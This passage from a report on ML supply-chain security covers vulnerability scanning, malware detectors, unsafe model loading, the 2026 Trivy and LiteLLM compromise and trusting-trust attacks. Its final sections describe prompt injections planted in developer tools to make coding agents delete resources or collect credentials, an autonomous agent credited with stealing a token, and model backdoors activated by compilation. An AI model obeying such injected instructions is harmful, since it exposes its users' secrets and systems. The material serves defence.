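The company has version 2.4.1, which lies between the two, so the scanner reports the flaw. The report can still be wrong, because Linux distributions often add a security fix to an old version of a program without moving to the new version number. A scanner that doesn't check the distribution's advisories will then report a flaw that the distribution has already fixed.

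The comparison also leaves out the company's own code. The scanner reports a flaw in a function that exports spreadsheets even if the training script never calls that function. In the study of Python packages described earlier, fewer than one in ten of the packages that depended on flawed code could reach it.

*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,077,946 packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and found that 21.6% had at least one known flaw somewhere among their dependencies. A company with thousands of components will soon have too many reports of flaws to investigate each one on the day it arrives, so it needs a way to rank them.

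### Which flaws to fix first

Most scanners rank flaws by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on factors such as whether an attacker can use the flaw over a network, whether they need a password first, and how much damage they could do. The score alone is a poor filter. In the npm sample, 42% of the flaws were "high", 26% were "critical", and fewer than 1% were "low", so a rule to fix everything high or critical would cover more than two thirds of the list.

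CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, of flaws that attackers have already used. It had about 1,500 entries at the end of 2025, out of more than 300,000 CVE numbers. The company should act at once on any flaw in the catalogue. A flaw's absence is only weak reassurance, because CISA waits for evidence of attacks and most entries concern widely used commercial products. AI tools appear occasionally. In May 2025, for example, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents.

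The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Small probabilities add up over a long list of flaws. If a company has 100 flaws with a 2% probability each, and they are independent, the chance that someone will try to exploit at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But that is the chance of an attack anywhere in the world, and the company may not be a target.

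Reachability analysis checks whether the company's own program can call the flawed function. The tool starts from the functions that run first and follows every call to map which functions can lead to which others. If no path leads to the flawed function, the flaw can probably wait. The method works only if somebody has recorded which function is flawed, and many advisories omit this. Python also makes the map incomplete, because a program can choose a function by name while it is running, and the tool may lose track when Python calls compiled C code. Both are common in ML software, so finding no path is a reason to lower a flaw's priority but not to delete it from the list.

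A sensible order is to start with flaws in the KEV catalogue on machines that outsiders can reach, then fix the reachable flaws with high EPSS scores, and leave most of the rest to ordinary updates. A few libraries may account for much of the work. In the npm sample, 23 flaws made up half the cases in which a package depended on something vulnerable.

Rankings can't help with a flaw that the scanner doesn't report. Ray's control dashboard has no login. This flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers disputed the entry because they had designed the dashboard that way, so some scanners did not report it. In March 2024, the security company Oligo described attackers using exposed Ray servers to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

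### Flaws that nobody has published

A scanner can match a component only against published flaws, and a flaw often takes years to be published. Robinson and colleagues measured the time from the first release that contained a flaw to the flaw's appearance in OSV or the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The median was about 71 months (nearly six years), and critical flaws took about four months longer than the rest. Until a flaw is published, scanning every hour reveals no more about it than scanning once a year. Scanning more often shortens only the delay between publication and the company's response. The typical flaw probably stays hidden even longer, because the study could include only flaws that someone eventually found.

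For 83% of the npm flaws, a fixed version was available before the flaw was announced, and the median fix came 19 days earlier. About 7% had no fix. A company that updates regularly will therefore have removed many flaws before its scanner can detect them, although updating quickly also exposes it to malicious releases.

The npm packages in the study date from September 2023, before AI systems were finding many flaws. In January 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, an encryption library used in most Linux systems, disclosed 12 flaws at once, all found by an AI system from the security company AISLE. Some had been in the code for more than 20 years. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

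Old, unchanged components are now more likely to get a batch of new CVE numbers overnight, so companies that run this software benefit more from frequent lookups. Attackers are also more likely than before to find an unpublished flaw, because they can search the same public code with similar systems. But a company no longer has to wait for strangers to examine the parts it cares about most. It could have an AI system search its model gateway or an obscure file parser, and then confirm the results by hand.

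Confirming results takes time, and volunteers do much of the work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. Nobody has yet produced a good measurement of how far AI has shortened the 71-month median delay. AI may lengthen the measured delay at first, because each published 20-year-old flaw raises the median.

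Meanwhile, the NVD has become less complete. NIST, which runs it, used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to nearly every CVE record. It cut this work back sharply in February 2024, and thousands of records built up without them. In April 2025, it stopped routinely updating records from before 2018. A year later, it announced that it would prioritise flaws listed in the KEV catalogue and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in other critical software.

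A scanner that relies on NVD's lists of affected products can miss a flaw that has a CVE number but no such list. OSV and GitHub's advisory database keep their own records of affected package names and versions. A Python team should use a scanner that checks at least one of them.

### How detectors judge unfamiliar code

Malicious code is hard to recognise because it uses the same functions as ordinary code. A program that installs a package and one that steals passwords may both need to run commands, read settings and download files. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, call this the gap between capability and intent.

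Static detectors examine code without running it. Some use rules written by people. For example, GuardDog, a free tool from Datadog, has rules that look for data flowing from a sensitive source, such as the machine's settings, to an outside address. Other detectors use machine learning. They turn a package into a list of numbers, such as how many times it runs a command, and compare the pattern with past examples. Static detectors are fast, but attackers can disguise code so that telltale words don't appear in the file.

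Behavioural detectors install or run the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing worth stealing, and record the files it opens and the network addresses it contacts. Disguising malicious code is less effective against these detectors because the code must still act to do harm. But malware can behave harmlessly if it detects the sandbox, or wait for a date or a machine that the test doesn't provide.

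Language-model detectors use a model to infer what the code is for. This is the closest method to human review, but it is slower and costs more per package.

### The SAP detector and its false alarms

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more realistic tests of a static detector. The researchers, from the software company SAP and elsewhere, counted how often each Python package used any of 215 security-related functions. They also counted suspicious sequences, such as collecting details about the machine and then contacting the network, and signs that the code was disguised. A machine learning model made of many small decision trees combined these counts into a score.

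The researchers then attacked their own detector by rewriting known malicious packages to do the same things with different-looking code, such as encoded web addresses or commands split into pieces. At a setting that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless packages, detection fell from 95% to 24%. After they added some of the rewritten packages to the training data, the detector caught 87% of newly disguised ones. The retraining helped less in practice, because only about a quarter of the malicious packages they found on PyPI used these disguises.

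For 37 days in spring 2025, the team collected every new PyPI release that contained source code, 91,949 in all. They counted 216 malicious ones. The same detector can be strict or lenient depending on the score at which it raises an alarm:

| Allowed false-alarm rate | Malicious releases caught | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.7% | 247 |
| 1% | 83.3% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 42.6% | 2.2 |
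| 0.05% | 35.6% | 0.9 |

A 0.1% false-alarm rate sounds tiny, but malicious releases are rare too. PyPI received about 2,485 releases a day, of which about six were malicious:

```text
false alarms:  2,479 harmless releases × 0.001 ≈ 2.5 a day
true alarms:   5.8 malicious releases × 0.426  ≈ 2.5 a day
```

So even at this strict setting, only about half of the alarms are real, and the detector misses more than half of the malicious releases. About one alarm in five is real at the 1% setting, and about one in fifty at the 10% setting.

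PyPI's maintainers have told researchers that they can spare about 20 minutes a week for this work. They dropped an earlier malware scanner after two years because of its false alarms. If each alarm takes about a minute to check, the 0.1% setting would require about 33 minutes a week for both true and false alarms, with the false ones taking about 15. Even the 0.05% setting would require about 21 minutes a week.

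A company can be less strict because it watches far fewer packages. Montaruli and colleagues also ran the detector on 584 packages used in a multinational software company's products, which had 1,596 releases during the same 37 days. At the setting that caught about 90% of malicious PyPI releases, the company would have had 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day, which would take a few minutes to review. But no attack hit any of these packages during those days, so the test didn't measure how well the detector catches attacks on them.

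### Eleven detectors on the same packages

The inventors of most detectors report impressive results from their own tests. Guo and colleagues tested 11 detectors on the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. In the selected results below, precision is the share of flagged packages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious packages that the tool flagged.

| Tool | Method | Precision | Recall |
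|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Static rules | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Packj, static mode | Static rules | 50.4% | 98.7% |
| Packj, trace mode | Running the package | 56.8% | 95.5% |
| SAP's 2023 detector, best version | Machine learning | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt from its paper | Language model | 98.2% | 44.4% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with examples of known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% |

Packj's static mode caught almost all the malicious packages because it flagged any package that used a sensitive function, which included most of the harmless ones. SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet their recall differed by 49 percentage points, so a company can learn little about an "AI-powered" scanner from the name of its model. SocketAI prompted the model to challenge its own findings, which often made it reverse a correct one, and it skipped files after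 the first 20. IntelGuard first retrieved similar examples from more than 8,000 threat reports and prompted the model to compare them with the new code.

Nearly half of the packages in this test were malicious, so precision would be much lower on a real registry. IntelGuard flagged 108 of the harmless packages, or about 1.5% of them. At PyPI's volume, it would raise about 37 false alarms a day and only five or six true ones. The number of false alarms might be lower in practice, because the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which tend to cause more of them.

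GuardDog's high score also calls for some caution, because the reviewers used GuardDog and another static tool to find the code to examine when deciding which packages were malicious. Malware that both tools missed was therefore harder to confirm. GuardDog did much worse in SAP's Python test, where it caught only 6.6% of malicious packages at a 1% false-alarm rate. The languages, samples and settings differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. A company should try a detector on its own packages before relying on a published score.

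Adding a second detector doesn't always help. Flagging every package that either GuardDog or Packj's static mode flagged would have caught 665 more malicious packages than GuardDog alone, but also raised 6,015 more false alarms. A better approach is to screen every package with a fast tool and pass only the suspicious ones to a slower tool. GuardDog took about 2.6 seconds per package, Packj's trace mode 18 seconds and SocketAI 146 seconds.

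Detectors also become less accurate with age. In *MALGUARD*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on malicious Python packages from 2021 and 2022. One caught 80% of packages from those years but only 53% of those from 2024. Guo and colleagues saw a similar decline in npm and found that it happened because malware had become simpler. Attackers had dropped the disguises that the detectors had learned to recognise, and four in five packages in the sample used no disguise. Some consisted of little more than one command in an installation script, much like the scripts of harmless packages.

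### CHASE, a detector made of language models

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a system in which several language models divide the work. A supervisor model plans the investigation. One worker model decodes disguised text and can run small pieces of code in a sandbox, and another looks up web addresses.

In one of the paper's examples, a package's installation script contained a long encoded string. The supervisor asked the worker to decode it, and the worker found a Windows command that downloaded a program from Dropbox. The supervisor then dropped the rest of its decoding plan and had the address checked. Seven security vendors had already flagged it, so CHASE reported the package as malicious.

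In a test on 3,000 Python packages, CHASE identified 98.4% of the 500 malicious ones on the first attempt. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages that it finished analysing, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, it would raise about two false alarms a day on PyPI, much like SAP's strictest settings, but it detects a far larger share of malicious packages. With only two errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, or up to seven false alarms a day. One of the errors was a harmless package that read its version number insecurely, which CHASE misclassified as malicious.

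CHASE took a median of 4.5 minutes per analysis. Running ten analyses at once on a single GPU server, it would need about 19 hours to check an average day's packages on PyPI, so it is better suited to rechecking packages that a faster tool has flagged. A company checking 43 releases a day, like the one in SAP's test, could run it on all of them in about 20 minutes.

CHASE reads only a package's installation script, the file that runs on import, and any files that file imports. Montaruli and colleagues found malicious code outside the installation script and the file that runs on import in 38 of the 92 packages their strict setting caught, though CHASE may have reached some of that code by following imports. Python can also run code from other files whenever it starts, as happened with LiteLLM 1.107.0. Toda and Mori have not yet tested CHASE on packages written to mislead it, for example with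 comments that tell the model the code is safe.

Some of the researchers behind the npm comparison built another detector with similar results. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 99.5% accurate, with two false alarms, and that it found 219 malicious packages on PyPI that nobody had reported. These discoveries are stronger evidence than a test score because the detector had no earlier labels for those packages to learn from.

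However, most packages in these tests were malicious from the start, often with a name that imitates a popular package. In the attacks on Ultralytics, PyTorch Lightning and LiteLLM, someone added a small amount of malicious code to a large, genuine library. This may be harder to detect, since the library already uses the network and handles credentials for legitimate reasons. Comparing the new release with the previous one would narrow the search to what changed. Good figures for this kind of attack are scarce.

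### Why loading a model can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One instruction can name a function to import, and another can tell Python to call it. This is useful for complicated objects, but the file's author chooses the function. Here is a harmless demonstration:

```python
class Demo:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran during loading",))
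```

If someone saves a `Demo` object as a pickle file, anyone who loads the file will see the message. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs system commands. The code runs before the user asks the model anything, so testing the model's answers doesn't protect the user.

SafeTensors avoids this by storing only the model's numbers, with their names and dimensions. ONNX, another format, also describes the model's structure, but with a limited set of mathematical operations. These formats remove much of the danger, but a SafeTensors file needs separate code that defines the model, and if that code comes from the same unknown source, the user still has to trust it.

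A restricted loader keeps the pickle format but refuses most functions. In PyTorch, the option `weights_only=True` allows only the types of data that model weights normally need. For years, security advice recommended it for untrusted models. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw that let a malicious file run code even with this option on. It affected versions 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0, released in January, already contained the fix, so teams that updated regularly were protected before the disclosure.

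### "Safe" settings and "Safe" labels

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six new flaws in two loaders that, like PyTorch's, were presented as safe: the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, which stores models from the scikit-learn library. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code, even though both loaders use files that describe the model in JSON, a plain text format that can't run anything by itself.

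A Keras model file could name a Python function that starts other programs instead of a network layer, and Keras would import and run it. The developers then allowed imports only from a short list of trusted modules, mainly Keras's own, but the researchers found a function inside Keras that switched safe mode off. Keras also ignored the safe-mode setting, without a warning, for files in an older format. Skops has users approve unfamiliar types before it loads them, but in two cases it checked one name and ran another.

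The developers of Keras and Skops have fixed all six, but the researchers argue that the file format never provided the real protection. If a loader can turn text into arbitrary Python objects, the text is effectively a program. Google's security team agreed, telling them that "models are code". ONNX is a safer format mainly because it can express less.

The team uploaded its attacks to Hugging Face, with permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Of the five model hubs the team studied, only Hugging Face had documented scanning. It labelled three of the six attacks "Unsafe", gave one no final label, and marked both of the main Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. One scanner identified pickle files by their extension, so it missed a malicious pickle file with a `.skops` extension. Hugging Face also gave the "Unsafe" label to harmless Keras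 models that contained a small piece of custom code.

Such labels can make people less cautious. In a survey of 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models, 44 were worried about hidden code when Keras's safe mode was off, but only eight were worried when it was on. The sample was small, but the result is worrying because a misleading "Safe" label can be worse than no label.

### Watching what a model does

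A company can load the model on an isolated machine and watch what the program does, instead of searching the file for dangerous instructions. This test works better for models than for ordinary packages, because loading a model is predictable. The program should read the model file and a few libraries, and use memory. It has no obvious reason to open a network connection or read the user's SSH keys.

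*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool built on this idea. The researchers ran about 1,600 models to learn what loading and running a model normally involves, and an expert checked each kind of action before adding it to a list, which has only 27 entries. RE-MOAT records every request the program makes to the operating system and raises an alarm if one isn't on the list.

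RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in its first test, including the PyTorch flaw and a Keras weakness that was not yet public, although the researchers had written no rules for any of them. They then loaded 77,974 models from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all were malicious. Nobody checked the other 77,951 by hand, so the number of malicious models it missed is unknown. The researchers also had to leave out nearly 11,000 models that needed extra software.

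On a smaller set of 334 models with known labels, PyTorch's restricted loader let no malicious model through but rejected 38% of the harmless ones, which may tempt users to switch it off. PickleBall, a loader that works out what a model needs from the source code of its library, rejected 20% of the harmless models. RE-MOAT had no false alarms, but it missed 21 of the 80 malicious models. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled those 21 as harmless, which gave RE-MOAT a perfect score. This seems fair for the 18 that only printed a message or did something similar, but a company that wants to block every file with unexpected code would still count them as misses.

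RE-MOAT could also miss a model that behaves well during a short test and attacks later. In the large test, the researchers monitored models only while they loaded, so they could have missed attacks like the PyTorch one in their demonstration, which took effect when the model was run. And because RE-MOAT monitors the computer and not the model's answers, it can't detect weights altered to give harmful answers to certain questions.

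### What each method finds, misses and needs

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | When it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE lookup | Published flaws in the versions on the inventory | Unpublished flaws, new malicious releases and unlisted components | Before installation, then again as databases change |
| Reachability analysis | Published flaws that the program can call | Some paths through compiled code or functions chosen at run time | After a change to the program or a new CVE |
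| AI search for flaws | Some flaws that nobody has published | An unknown share of the rest | Before adopting an important component, or after a major update |
| Static malware detector | Suspicious functions and data flows | Disguised code and code that looks ordinary | Before installation, in seconds |
| Sandbox run | Harmful actions during the test | Code that waits or recognises the sandbox | Before installation, in seconds to minutes |
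| Language-model detector | Code with a suspicious purpose, including some disguised code | Files it doesn't read, and possibly code written to mislead it | Before installation, usually in minutes |
| Restricted model loader | Functions and data types outside its list, which it blocks | Flaws in the loader and malicious code supplied separately | Every time a model loads |
| Model-file scanner | Known dangerous patterns in formats it supports | New techniques and unsupported formats | On upload or after download |
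| Dynamic model analysis | Unexpected use of files, programs or the network | Delayed attacks and altered answers | On an isolated machine before first use |

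## Can the scanners, build systems and coding agents be trusted?

All the checks described so far rely on software that could itself be malicious. A scanner often has more access than the code it inspects. Trend Micro explains that scanners need broad read access, including to a machine's settings, its configuration files and the memory of the build job. Anyone who takes over a scanner can read the same things.

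In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy, a popular free scanner from Aqua Security. Malicious versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM and the phone and messaging library telnyx, followed within eight days.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM and telnyx

In late February, an attacker stole a powerful GitHub token through a workflow in Trivy's build pipeline. Outsiders could start the workflow by proposing a code change, and it ran with access to the project's secrets. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, and the later attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

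Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1 but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. The attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets over the next few days, according to a copy of Trivy's advisory from GCVE (2026).

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker returned on March 19, published a malicious version of Trivy (0.69.4), and tampered with two ready-made pipeline steps, trivy-action and setup-trivy. Pipelines usually request such a step by a version tag, a label that points to one saved state of the code (a commit). The project's owner can move a tag to another commit. The attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags and all seven of setup-trivy's, so pipelines that requested an old version got new code. The new commits carried the original authors' names, dates and messages.

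The first half of the malicious script collected credentials, and the second half ran the normal Trivy scan, so users saw the results they expected. GitHub hides secrets in its logs, but the malware read the secrets from the build machine's memory and sent them to a misspelt version of Aqua's web address. If that failed, it could use a stolen token to create a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and upload the encrypted data there.

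LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses in this pipeline: it did not pin Trivy to a version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries. On March 24, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, but a bug made its startup file launch another copy of Python, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of resources. Engineers found the malware while investigating one such crash.

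Three days later, attackers published two malicious versions of telnyx, also directly to PyPI. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and telnyx traces both attacks to a token exposed through Trivy, but Telnyx (2026) said in its own notice that it was still investigating how the attackers got its credentials. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) also points out that nobody has published the build job, token or PyPI login that would connect the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks step by step.

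| Malicious component | First available (UTC) | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | March 19, 17:43 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | March 19, 17:43 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4, the program | March 19, 18:22 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub | March 19, 18:24 | Up to 3 days 7 hours, across several versions |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 24, 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes, or about 40 minutes |
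| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | March 27, 03:51 | 3 hours 42 minutes, or up to 6 hours 22 minutes |

The Docker Hub figure, from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), is longer because the attacker published more malicious images on March 22, after Aqua thought it had contained the attack.

LiteLLM reported the shorter window for its package, and Telnyx reported the longer one for telnyx, saying only that PyPI had quarantined the releases "by 10:13". PyPI's figures are probably more reliable because it runs the registry, and its download count for LiteLLM supports this. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, which is about 780 a minute over PyPI's window of 2 hours 32 minutes. Over LiteLLM's window of 40 minutes, it would be nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with the usual 1,700 or so for all versions together. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations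 were unpinned and took the newest version.

### How many organisations did the attacks reach?

In August 2026, headlines reported that the LiteLLM attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. Both figures need correcting.

These figures come from the security company CloudSEK, which obtained files that the attackers had collected. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the 434,000 figure is a count of captured files and transfers, and that it could not say how many separate jobs they represent. The 2,500 organisations are those whose names or web domains it matched to the files. A match indicates whose system a file probably came from, but it doesn't prove that anyone used a stolen credential. CloudSEK would not say whether any organisation had disputed its inclusion.

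Most of the exposure came before the malicious LiteLLM releases. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisations' records and found that 95% showed activity before March 24, which points to Trivy as the source. SecurityWeek later updated *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* to reflect this. In those records, 56% of the matches are rated high-confidence. The number of secrets per organisation can also mislead, because one row lists 3,459 secrets from only six files.

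Other counts probably don't independently confirm CloudSEK's. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found 433,909 files linked to 2,488 business domains. These totals are so close to CloudSEK's that both companies probably examined the same stolen archive. Attackers therefore probably captured files from roughly 2,000 organisations, but the number that suffered further harm is unknown.

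A few victims are confirmed or nearly certain. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers stole a European Commission cloud key through Trivy on March 19. The Commission had received the malicious version as a normal update. Its security team got the first alerts five days later, on March 24. The attackers took about 92 GB of compressed data. The security company Checkmarx and the AI company Mercor also confirmed that attackers had reached their systems.

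### Thompson's compiler

A company could respond to the Trivy attack by reading the source code of every tool it uses. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 why even this would not be enough. His example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into a file the computer can run. Suppose a compiler contains two hidden rules:

```text
when compiling the login program:  add a secret password
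when compiling the compiler:       add both of these rules
```

The attacker writes these rules into the compiler's source code, compiles it once, and then deletes them from the source. The source code now looks clean, but whenever someone uses the infected compiler to build a new one, the second rule puts both rules into the new compiler. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) calls the result a self-replicating backdoor.

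In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson suggested that "perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software". In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), he also warned that he could have used the trick on "any program-handling program", not just a compiler, and that such bugs get harder to find at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor.

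Forty-two years later, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, built a working example using strip, an ordinary utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. A Linux distribution therefore runs strip on nearly everything it builds. The researchers tampered with one copy of strip among the ready-made tools from which the NixOS distribution builds itself. That copy infected the next copy of strip, which the system had just compiled from clean source code, and each infected copy infected the one after it. Checking only the compiler would not have revealed the attack. The final system built without errors, and almost every program in its graphical installer contained the backdoor.

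### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler. Many compilers are built with a copy of themselves. To check one of these, called A here, someone takes an unrelated compiler, T, and does the following:

1. Compile A's source code with T. The result is a new compiler, A1.
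2. Compile A's source code again, this time with A1. The result is A2.
3. Compare A2 with the released copy of A, bit by bit.

A1 will not be identical to A, because T translates code in its own way. But A1 and a clean A come from the same source code, so they should do the same thing and produce identical results when they compile A's source. If the released A contains hidden rules that are not in its source, A2 will lack them and will not match A. If a different compiler built A, the first step uses that compiler's source code instead.

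T can be slow or have other flaws, but it must not contain a hidden rule that recognises A's source code and adds the same backdoor. A match doesn't prove that the source code is harmless. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used throughout the industry, and a small compiler that had been corrupted on purpose.

The method is hard to apply to a whole ML stack:

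- **Closed software.** NVIDIA does not publish the full source code of its CUDA compiler, so an outsider cannot rebuild it.
- **No second compiler.** T must be able to compile A's source code, and specialised GPU tools have few alternatives.
- **Builds that vary.** The comparison works only if the builds are reproducible, and many are not.
- **Code compiled during use.** PyTorch can generate and compile code while a model is running, so some of the code has no official copy to compare.

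A compiler can change a model's behaviour even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied deep learning compilers, which convert a model into a faster form for particular hardware. They made models with a backdoor that had no effect before compilation and that four detectors missed. After an official, unmodified compiler had processed the models, the backdoor worked on every input that contained the trigger. A company should therefore test the compiled model it will run, as well as the original.

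Diverse double-compiling is mainly a job for compiler makers and Linux distributions. None of the AI toolchain attacks described in this report needed anything as elaborate as Thompson's trick, and for most companies a scanner that can read a publishing token is a more urgent problem.

A company can apply a simpler version of Wheeler's idea to scanners by running two unrelated ones on the same component and investigating large differences. It can also regularly scan a package with a known flaw to see whether the scanner reports it. These checks would reveal a scanner that had stopped working or was hiding results. They would not have caught the malicious Trivy, which produced normal reports, so a scanner's access matters more than its output.

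### What to check in a build pipeline

**Pinned steps.** Someone should search the pipeline's files for steps that use a tag and replace each tag with a full commit hash:

```yaml
uses: example/scan-action@v2      # a tag, which can move
uses: example/scan-action@57a97c7e7821a5776cebc9bb87c984fa69cba8f1
```

PyPI recommends zizmor, a free tool that finds insecure workflows. Pinning protected many Trivy users, but not every pin was enough. The advisory listed users who had pinned trivy-action to a commit as unaffected only if that commit was safe and dated from after April 9, 2025. A pinned step can fetch other steps or programs by a movable label, so the reviewer also has to check what it downloads. They should also check that the commit belongs to the project's main history, because GitHub can display a commit from an outsider's copy under the original project's address.

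**Tokens.** The company should record what each token can do, when it expires and which jobs can read it. BoostSecurity Labs' *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) recommends splitting workflows into jobs that each receive only the secrets they need, and using short-lived credentials. After a break-in, the company should cancel all the old tokens before issuing new ones, even if this stops releases for a day. It should then try the old tokens to confirm that they fail. Aqua replaced its secrets gradually, which kept the pipeline working but may have exposed the new ones to the attacker.

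**Release rights.** The company needs a list of every person and automated account that can change the release workflow or approve a release. It can test its release rules by attempting a harmless release without approval. An alert on changes to those rules is just as important, because in the October attack on LiteLLM an owner's token was enough to switch the rules off. Workflows that outsiders can start should have no access to secrets.

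**Separation.** After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. The scanning job can work on a copy of the files, without publishing credentials, and return only a report. The publishing job should run as little outside software as possible and confirm that the files it releases have the same hashes as the files that passed the scan. A shared cache can defeat this separation, as it did at Ultralytics. To test the separation, an engineer can add a temporary step to the scanning job that lists the names, but not the values, of every secret it can reach. If the list includes a publishing token, the jobs are not properly separated.

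**Outgoing connections.** CERT-EU advises companies to watch for build jobs that contact unknown addresses or read unexpected secrets. A rule that allowed only approved addresses would have blocked the malware's first attempt to send data out, but it might not have stopped the upload to GitHub, which most pipelines need to reach.

### Coding agents as components

A coding agent combines risks that companies usually try to keep apart. It installs packages, reads text written by strangers, and often runs with the developer's passwords and keys. Okta says developers often connect AI agents to production systems with permanent tokens, outside any formal security programme.

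A coding agent can try to install a package that doesn't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 language models write 576,000 code samples. About 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models were invented, compared with about 22% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. An attacker can therefore collect the names that recur and register them on PyPI, a practice known as slopsquatting. Those models are now old, and current agents probably invent fewer names because they can search the registry. But a search will also find a name that an attacker has registered, so the company should also check how old the package is, who publishes it and whether anyone else uses it.

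Attackers can also compromise a coding agent through the text it reads, such as web pages, bug reports and code comments. Hiding commands in this text is called prompt injection, and it can work because language models cannot reliably distinguish such commands from their user's instructions. Attackers have also put such commands into developer tools. In July 2025, someone modified Amazon's Q coding extension to include instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but the instructions did not work. The next month, malicious releases of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, used AI agents already on victims' machines to search for passwords. Aviatrix (2026) describes a similar attack in February 2026 on Trivy's extension for the VS Code editor. Two versions on the OpenVSX registry contained hidden prompts, absent from the public source code, that tried to make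 developers' AI tools collect data.

Agents also use plug-ins, which bring in their own dependencies. CloudSEK reports that one developer got LiteLLM 1.82.8 through a plug-in running inside the Cursor coding tool, without choosing to install LiteLLM. The inventory should therefore include plug-ins, pinned to exact versions, with automatic updates switched off where possible.

### Testing something that behaves differently each time

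A company can check some parts of an agent the way it checks ordinary software. It can verify the hash of the agent's program, pin its plug-ins, and compare its settings and permissions with an approved copy. If the model runs on the company's own machines, the company can also verify the hash of its weights. These checks can't establish what the agent will do, because the same request can produce different commands on different runs.

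Repeated tests can estimate how often an agent makes a particular mistake. Suppose a company gives an agent 300 realistic tasks, and the agent never installs an unapproved package. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over 1,000 tasks a month, a 1% rate would mean about ten unapproved packages. The company would have to repeat the tests after any change to the model, the instructions or the plug-ins.

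Such a result is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not pick a task at random. They can try thousands of versions of a hidden command on their own copy of the agent and use the one that works best.

Controls that don't depend on the model are a more reliable way to limit what the agent can do. A network rule that allows downloads only from the company's own package server applies to every run, whereas the agent may not always follow the instruction "never install new packages". The company can also run the agent in a container that holds no personal passwords or publishing keys, and require a person to approve changes to the lockfile or build scripts. An engineer can test these limits by trying to break them from inside the container, and the result will be the same each time. If the agent needs some credentials, the company can place a fake key beside the real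 ones and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

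## How is risk turned into a checking schedule?

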